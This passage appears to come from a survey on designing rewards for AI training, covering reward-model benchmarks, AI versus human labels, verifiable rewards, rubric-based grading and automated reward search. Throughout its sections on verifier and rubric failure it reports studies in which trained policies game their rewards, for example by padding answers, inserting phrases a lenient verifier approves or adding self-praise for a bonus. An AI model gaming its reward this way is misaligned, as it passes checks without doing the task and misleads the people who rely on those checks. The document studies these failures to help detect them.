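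To fix this, they score each answer at the low end of its plausible range. C's range is very wide after one comparison, so the policy chooses A. Regret then shrinks with more data, provided the comparisons cover the best policy's answers well enough. A KL penalty gives some of the same protection, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that labelers have often compared answers from a different model, so the reward may be unreliable even for the policy's original answers.

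Regret can also stay high because training is slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. This happens if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, and uses most of its range to separate them from answers the policy would almost never produce. A less accurate reward model whose scores differ more among the likely answers can then raise the true reward faster. Policies differ in which answers they are likely to produce, so a reward model that works well for one may work badly for another.

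### What benchmark scores predict

Most developers compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. A prominent one is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be 25 percent accurate.

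Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it picks answers on other benchmarks. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven such benchmarks. The correlation between the models' scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues got quite different results when they trained a policy against 17 of the reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had been built from a different line of language models than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient,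 and advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Other studies agree that accuracy is a weak guide to the results of training:

- *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak relationship between accuracy on the first RewardBench and policy regret.
- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher score on that benchmark went with worse results.
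- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of individual users' preferences. Their rankings of reward models had correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 with the rankings after PPO training.
- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in a simulated true reward stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative.

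The last of these also tried a corrected measure of accuracy, which ignores cases where the reward model ranks two answers the wrong way round but scores the worse one below the policy's average. Training will generally not make that answer more common. The correction usually improved the prediction, but the prediction remained weak.

Two reward models can also reach the same verdicts for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write an analysis before naming the better answer. On their version of RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 and RRM-32B scored 88.5. The policy they trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. With RRM-32B, the reward rose steadily while the policy's performance on other tests collapsed. When RRM-32B picked the right answer, its stated reasons missed the real difference between the answers 37 percent of the time, compared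 with 20 percent for Qwen3-14B. In one example of this error, a reward model preferred a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points.

Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone made its reasons worse, raising that figure to 29 percent, but hardly changed its accuracy. When Lai and colleagues rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, the figure fell to 15 percent and accuracy rose to 92.0. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference reasons and to grade the others against them, so these figures partly measure agreement with that model.

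A developer can reasonably use a benchmark to discard weak reward models, or to choose one for picking among finished answers. For choosing a reward model to train with, a short trial run with the actual policy is more informative. Such a run can reveal problems like the one reported in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where a reward model with 7 billion parameters drove the policy towards longer and longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

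### Choices left to people

People who learn a reward from judgements still have to make decisions that affect what the policy will do, such as whose judgements to use. Leike and colleagues deliberately left this open, along with how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The Bradley-Terry model combines them by default. Suppose 75 percent of labelers always prefer recipes in metric units and the rest always prefer cups and ounces. The model will fit a reward for metric recipes that is 1.1 higher, just as it would if every labeler had a mild preference for metric and chose it 75 percent of the time. A policy trained hard on that reward will give everyone metric recipes.

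Developers also have to check labelers' work, since a small batch of bad labels can have wide effects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of sound and harmful advice, with the harmful answer marked as better. These models also favored harmful answers to general questions.

Developers must also choose which answers to compare. In the feeding example, a few recordings of a spoon behind the head would have exposed the mistake. The policy's answers change during training, so comparisons collected beforehand gradually become less relevant. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model for this shift, and policies trained this way won more head-to-head comparisons than those trained with ordinary PPO.

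Developers must also decide how much each kind of evidence counts, which they often do implicitly when they mix datasets. Malik and colleagues found that one collection of comparisons made reward models better at safety and staying on topic, while another made them better at factual accuracy, so the proportions affect which responses score highly.

People can also give other kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for types of behavior, and comparisons between types of behavior. The last two generally worked best across ten control tasks, but demonstrations worked best in one, which involved controlling a swimming robot. The feedback came from a program with access to the true reward, so the study can't show which kind people give most reliably.

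### Human labels and AI labels

Many developers now have a language model do some or all of the labeling. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that people preferred policies trained on AI labels and policies trained on human labels at similar rates in three text tasks. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also concludes that AI labels can match human ones for summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost, but warns that an AI judge's biases and overconfidence can distort the objective.

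Extra labels reduce random error but not bias. Suppose people choose the shorter of two correct answers 60 percent of the time, while an AI judge chooses the longer one 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on a million of the AI's labels will reliably learn to reward length. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) therefore considers a large set of AI labels together with a smaller set of human ones. Even 1,000 human labels can be a useful check. If the AI judge disagrees with people on 20 percent of those pairs, the true rate is probably between 17.5 and 22.5 percent. Developers can then see whether the disagreements share a feature, such as length, and whether people disagree with one another just as often.

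Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide AI labelling in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their annotators could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones to find its mistakes. For each mistake, they found up to eight similar pairs of responses and had language models label them, using relevant human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs, which they then expanded to 26 million without further human labelling.

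One of the resulting reward models, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, the highest score in the ranking that Malik and colleagues published. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model acting as a judge, scored 79.5. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also report that removing parts of the process confirmed the value of the human annotation. These results are good evidence for using a small amount of careful human labeling to direct a large amount of AI labeling, although benchmark accuracy predicts training results poorly.

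### What a single score tells a person

If a reward model returns a single number, a person can see which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher and convert the gap into a predicted chance that labelers would prefer that answer. They can't safely compare scores for different prompts because, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the labelers' choices. A 7 for a poem and a 4 for an answer to a tax question therefore don't mean that the poem is better. The person also can't tell from the 7 whether it came from the poem's imagery, length or flattery of the reader. They have to run the model to find out how another poem would score, and if it favors long poems, there is no separate weight for length that they could lower.

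## Writing the reward as tests and rubrics

Developers can make a reward easier to understand by writing down what an answer must do and checking each answer against those requirements. This is simplest when a program can check the answer. For a math problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests, which check that a given input produces the right output. For a formal proof, software such as Lean checks each step. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

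Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 models and reports that most open reasoning models now rely on the method. Training often uses an algorithm called GRPO. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, those two each score +1.73 and the others each score −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from that question.

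### Errors in automatic checks

Different kinds of verifier tend to make different mistakes. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, because equal answers such as "1/2" and "0.5" don't match as text. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong answers, because they cover only some inputs. An automated attacker got a repair known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Lean, a proof checker, confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or model may have translated the original problem incorrectly.

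A language model can serve as the verifier instead. It handles unexpected formats better but tends to accept wrong answers. On one set of math problems, a model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers, whereas a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers but easier to exploit during training.

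The rate of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause them. Suppose a verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones, at random. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so being right is worth 0.7 instead of 1. The policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and the model's accuracy on a math benchmark still rose from 5 to 72 percent, compared with 76 percent without the reversals. (A different model collapsed when they reversed 30 percent.)

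Errors that the policy can trigger are much worse. When researchers made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, versus 85.6 percent with a correct verifier. In another study, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi caution that the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

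When a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a policy gets 50 percent of answers right, and another 10 percent are wrong answers that the verifier accepts, for an average reward of 0.6. If training changes those shares to 30 and 60 percent, the average reward rises to 0.9. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes when this happens. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the effect by training a policy against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact checker scores every answer. Training against one overly generous verifier reduced the true reward in every repetition, and training against a second reduced it even more.

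### From one test to a list of criteria

Many useful answers, such as medical advice, can't be checked against a single known result. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore give each prompt its own rubric, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the verifier marks the answer as meeting that criterion and 0 otherwise. A math check is the special case with one criterion.

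Suppose a patient asks how to treat an infection, and the answer is graded on three criteria. The answer meets the second and third, but for the first it names the right drug and leaves out the dose. A lenient verifier accepts the drug's name as enough to meet the first criterion, while a strict one does not.

| Criterion | Weight | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right drug and its dose | 5 | 1 | 0 |
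| Explains when to get urgent help | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions the main side effects | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

With the lenient verifier, adding the dose would earn nothing, so training gives the policy no reason to include it.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write rubrics, but this is expensive. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues instead had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on a reference answer. The models also labeled each criterion, and the researchers gave each label a weight: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall, a mistake to avoid (0.9).

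They also trained policies with several kinds of reward and tested them on held-out HealthBench prompts. In the rubric runs shown here, the verifier read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of using the weighted sum.

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
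| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer made more difference than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric. But HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, so this test could miss faults that rubrics share. *RubricBench* (2026) measured how accurately judges chose between answers using different rubrics, and found a 27 percent gap in favor of human-written ones.

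Models can improve the rubrics they draft. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a method that splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes criteria that overlap or don't help tell good answers from bad, and adjusts the weights so that related criteria don't count too much. The method made language-model judges more accurate.

A model-written criterion can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, including infection. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, but the rubric gave full marks on that point for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant that the drug never works. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while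 an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions, and an attacker model wrote answers to exploit the rubrics. An unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8 to 26 percent of questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. These rates also depend heavily on the model that judges whether an answer is unsupported. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, changing only that model's setup moved the rate from 33 to 76 percent.

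Developers can also revise rubrics during training, because a rubric written beforehand may not cover behaviors that the policy learns later. Some methods do this by comparing pairs of answers and adding criteria for the differences that matter. To explain a score from such a run, a person needs the version of the rubric used at that step.

### Verifier failure

Verifier failure occurs when the verifier credits an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, as with the missing dose. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this develops during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. In each field, they did one run with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B).

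A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 percent of criteria in each field.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the verifier had started crediting since the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

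| Verifier | Wrong share of newly credited criteria, medicine | Wrong share, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the weak verifier's new credit was for things the answers had not done. The policy had still improved earlier, with the panel's reward for its answers rising from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. That reward then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit given wrongly again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

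The panel can make mistakes too, but its unanimous rejections matched medical and science experts' verdicts reasonably well on a separate set of answers (about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement). Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

They sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The examples here are invented:

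- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0 percent).** The criterion requires a drug and a dose, and the answer gives only the drug.
- **Treating something unstated as stated (34.6 percent).** The criterion requires a warning not to drive, and the answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4 percent).** The criterion requires a particular antibiotic, and the answer discusses antibiotics in general.

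The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A developer who tests a verifier on answers with these faults is therefore likely to find the errors that matter, whichever model grades the answers.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics:

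1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy gives those answers when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average when it sees only the question.
4. Subtract the average from step 2 from the average in step 3.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it.

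Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. A developer could therefore have used the gap, but not the verifier's reward, to tell roughly when to stop training.

The signal works because the policy already writes good answers when it can see the criteria. In the medical run, the panel scored those answers about 0.81 on average, more than twice the policy's best score without the rubric. But the method treats the rubric as the standard, so narrowing the gap between answers written with and without it can't show that the rubric is good.

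### Biases that no criterion mentions

A verifier may also favor features unrelated to the rubric, such as self-praise. Language models have many such biases at once, which makes any one of them hard to study. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding known biases to a verifier. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the usual rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a particular format, a blessing for the reader, and self-praise. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset, for eight runs in all.

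The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to exploit features sooner if they were already associated with good answers. In health answers, blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers early in training, and exploitation began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were 0.57 times as high in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 460. A trial run of 200 steps would have missed three of the six cases.

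Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while ordinary rubric training raised it to 47.4. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that estimates from training logs when such behavior began, without seeing the bonus. Its estimate was within 16 steps in five runs and off by 82 steps in the sixth.

### Rubric failure

Rubric failure occurs when an answer scores well on correctly applied criteria but is still worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the original model with the one they had trained on medical questions using the strong verifier. Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not.

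The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but it lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be misleading or bloated. The qualities missing from the list then get worse, much as omitted attributes do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since nobody retrained with a different balance of criteria.

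The weighted sum may also be part of the problem. In the infection example, an answer that gives only the right drug and dose scores 0.5, and so does an answer that covers urgent help and side effects but names no drug. With thirty criteria, a policy has many more ways to offset a bad decision with points from other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and combining the criteria in different ways. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt, and appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

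| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that cancel the credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters in response to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever", and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shorter answers barely helped. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Most of the loss remained even with the best method, so the weighted sum can't fully explain it. Missing criteria may account for some of the rest.

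A drawback of grouping is that the verifier must judge several requirements together, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that verifiers often accept an answer that meets only some of them. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while rewriting each group as a single description recovered 7.5. Before grouping criteria, a developer should therefore check that the verifier can apply the combined version.

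### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, the source of the earlier medical example of over-optimization, tests a simple remedy, which is to ignore a random selection of each rubric's criteria at each training step. This is meant to stop a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward every time. In the infection example, dropping the criterion about side effects would give the answer without a dose 8/8 from the lenient verifier and 3/8 from the strict one. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.

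With an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised average scores late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, as graded by a stronger reference judge. Dropout rates of 30 to 50 percent worked best, and 60 percent was slightly worse than no dropout. Keeping all the criteria but giving more weight to those on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

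Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the reference judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peak scores with and without dropout differed by only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science, so a developer who can tell when to stop training gains less from dropout.

The method is also weaker when criteria overlap. If two criteria cover the same requirement and the program independently drops each half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. But dropout doesn't make a lenient verifier stricter. Whenever the drug criterion is in use, an answer that omits the dose still gets full credit on that criterion.

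### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can also look for faults in a rubric before they train on it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this with a group of language models:

1. One model writes a rubric for a prompt.
2. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A repairer revises the rubric so that this answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria survive.
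4. The attack and repair repeat for up to seven rounds, ending early if several rounds bring no accepted change.

In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris. An answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks until a repair to the rubric added a check for this error.

Yang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Repairing the rubrics raised this accuracy from 70.1 to 77.1 percent on average over nine test sets, 3.1 points more than the best competing method. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so it took about as long to read as before.

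Writing out a bad answer was important, since accuracy reached only 71.7 percent when the attacker just described possible defects. The method still depends on the judge recognizing a defect, and a mistake by the judge can add a bad criterion to the rubric. The evidence that repair reduces reward hacking is also indirect, because it comes from the finished policies, which kept their lead when the evaluation adjusted for length and formatting.

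### What a person can learn by reading a rubric

A person who reads the infection rubric can see that the drug and dose are worth half the reward, and can change that weight without editing the rest. They could also spot the mistake in a criterion that gives full marks for "0.0%" when no trials exist. But a person could read only a sample of the criteria for a large training set. Mahmoud and colleagues counted 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for 500 prompts, or about 26 each. At that rate, the 12,519 prompts in their medical training set would have about 324,000 criteria.

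Even someone who read all the rubric criteria would not know how the verifier applies them. A reader cannot tell from "Names the right drug and its dose" whether an answer that omits the dose scores 1.0 or 0.5. To find out, they would have to give the verifier such an answer and check the score.

Missing criteria are harder to find because nothing in the rubric shows where they should be. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test that can reveal some of them before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Those last two changes were no larger than the change from rewording an answer without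 altering its meaning, which was about 1 point. The reward as a whole favored mentioning one more item over keeping the key advice, although no criterion contained that preference. The policy trained on it wrote answers that were four times as long and often made the main decision hard to find.

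## Searching for a reward automatically

People who write a reward or a rubric have to guess how a policy trained on it will behave. A program can instead train a policy on each of many rewards and keep the reward whose policy does best. To compare the trained policies, the designer has to supply a separate score, called the outer measure.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated this search formally. An agent learns in an environment $E$ using a reward $r$, and a fitness function $F$ scores $h$, the full history of what it did there. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average fitness across environments:

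$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F(h_{r,E})\right]$$

The best reward may not resemble $F$, because real agents have limited time and experience and may learn faster from another reward. An agent that could always find the best behavior for $F$ would gain nothing from a different reward. More generally, Sorg, Singh and Lewis write in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent is limited, its designer can benefit by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

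Singh and colleagues' first experiment used the food-and-water grid world that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants, where a thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness was the number of steps without hunger. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each with four values, and this one led to the highest fitness over 75,000 steps:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
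| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. This gives it an immediate reason to drink, while the next meal may be many steps away. Every reward that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst had a penalty like this. Much larger penalties made the agent drink so much that it didn't eat enough.

This learner did very poorly with the obvious reward, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, although the algorithms in Booth and colleagues' experiment could learn from it.

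The reward of 1.0 for being fed but thirsty probably had little effect, though it looks like a strange preference, because it applies only when thirst returns right after a meal. Readers of a reward found by search can't assume every number in it has a purpose.

A second experiment compared 54,000 reward functions in a setting where food came in boxes but was absent for the first half of the agent's life. The best one rewarded the agent for opening boxes even before there was food, so the agent was ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

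### Reward code written by language models

Singh and colleagues could try every reward on their list because each had only a few values. A reward for a robot hand could be almost any program, so the search needs a source of sensible candidates. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the language model GPT-4. Their method works like this:

1. Give the model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, leaving out any existing reward. Ask for a reward in Python with named terms.
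2. Generate 16 rewards. Some may not run, but at least one did in every environment tested.
3. Train a policy on each working reward and score it on the outer measure, such as how often the hand completes the task.
4. Take the best reward of the round and summarize how each of its terms, and the outer measure, changed during training.
5. Give the model that reward and summary, ask for 16 new versions, and repeat.

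For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 candidates. The summaries in step 4 help because a single score doesn't show which term is causing a problem. Without them, average scores on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the task designers' own rewards on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another, or 83 percent in total. The average normalized improvement was 52 percent. Other people had tuned the training settings for the human-written rewards, which makes the result more impressive. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that did much better correlated negatively.

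### Newer searches and expert rewards

Eureka asks the model to revise the best reward from the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. *R²E* (2026) points out this weakness. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let an AI agent read the full record of every candidate, including failures, and decide what to try next. With 128 candidates per task, the agent's best rewards led to an average success rate of 91.8 percent on ten two-handed robot tasks. Eureka reached 79.2 percent with the same budget and language model, and four other methods reached 64.0 to 74.1 percent. On traffic signals, where policies get feedback at every step, all the methods ended up about equal.

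That study mainly compares search methods with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, compared generated rewards with hand-written ones in 13 environments, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After up to three revisions, the generated rewards had the higher average in seven environments and the hand-written ones in six, often by very little. These results show how much the answer depends on the task:

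| Success rate | No added reward | Generated once | Generated and revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Search a corridor for a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

In the door task, one generated reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so a hundred steps earned 2 points, while the environment gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. Success rates in this task varied far more between generated rewards (a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points) than between training runs with the same reward (0.3 percentage points). A designer who generates one reward and trains on it therefore takes a large risk.

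GT Sophy, a superhuman agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, is a much harder comparison. Experts had refined its reward over time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only a short instruction to win races, obey the rules and be a good sport. In each of four rounds, the system trained five agents, a model that can process video picked the best one, and a person commented on how it drove. The researchers ran this search ten times. All ten final agents stayed within limits on collisions and time off the course that were based on GT Sophy's driving, and three had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy.

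### Specifying the outer measure

Automatic search moves the problem of specifying the goal from the reward to the outer measure. If the outer measure for the mug-moving robot counts only deliveries within five seconds, the search will favor rewards that teach the robot to drop the mug, even if the reward code looks sensible.

The outer measure only has to rank finished policies, so a designer can choose one that is closer to the goal than a training reward. It can be a rare success, a slow test or a person's opinion, none of which would work well as the reward for every step.

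That choice can still go wrong. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had no formula for good sportsmanship, so their search relied on the model's comparisons between agents. The model agreed with people who knew the game 74 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. To evaluate the final agents, the researchers measured time spent in contact with other cars. They also had to measure time off the course because some agents were gaining places by taking illegal shortcuts.

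Eureka's automatic search for a reward to teach a simulated humanoid to run had a similar problem. When a person described what was wrong with each gait and the model revised the reward from that description, the resulting agent ran a little slower than the one from the automatic search. But a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower agent.

### The luck of the winner

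Even with a perfect outer measure, the best score in a search usually overstates how good the winning reward is. Suppose that 16 rewards are equally good, and that chance differences between training runs add an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The probability that all 16 errors are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{16}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single error is below $x$. The largest error therefore exceeds 1 in 94 percent of searches. It averages about 1.77 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*), so the winning reward looks about 1.8 standard deviations better than it is, even though it is no better than the other 15.

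If success rates vary by 5 percentage points between training runs, this is an apparent gain of 9 points. With 400 candidates, it would be about 15 points.

Usually some candidates really are better than others. If their true quality varies as much as the error does, the winner will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average candidate. The search has then found a good reward, but only half of the measured lead is real.

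Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions, which involves the same kind of selection. When a loop repeatedly chose instructions using 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on questions it had not used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

The simplest remedy is to train new policies on the winning reward, using different random seeds, and report only those policies' scores. Ma, Liang and colleagues did five new training runs for each final reward. *MLREF* (2026) describes a method that runs three complete searches, keeps the best one, and trains on the resulting reward with five independent seeds. But the bias returns if someone retrains ten finalists and reports only the best result.

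A designer should also keep some environments or questions out of the search until the end, because fresh seeds don't help if the reward suits only the ones used in the search. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search through 50 rewards that ranked the candidates by their test-set scores after each round, so the winner's test score doesn't measure performance on unseen questions.

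Li and colleagues' results also need careful interpretation. All their searches used the same training seed, and the reported success rates are the best scores seen during the search. They trained again with the winning rewards on five other seeds, but only to plot learning curves. In a power-grid task, they chose the winning reward using the same 16 scenarios they call held-out. Every method had the same number of candidates, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than their scores.

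Both checks rely on the outer measure, so neither can reveal a flaw in it, but a person who watches the trained policy may notice one. In the Gran Turismo experiment, replacing the person's comments with a language model's reduced the number of final agents that met the driving limits from all ten to three. One of the researchers wrote all the human comments, so a less expert reviewer might help less.

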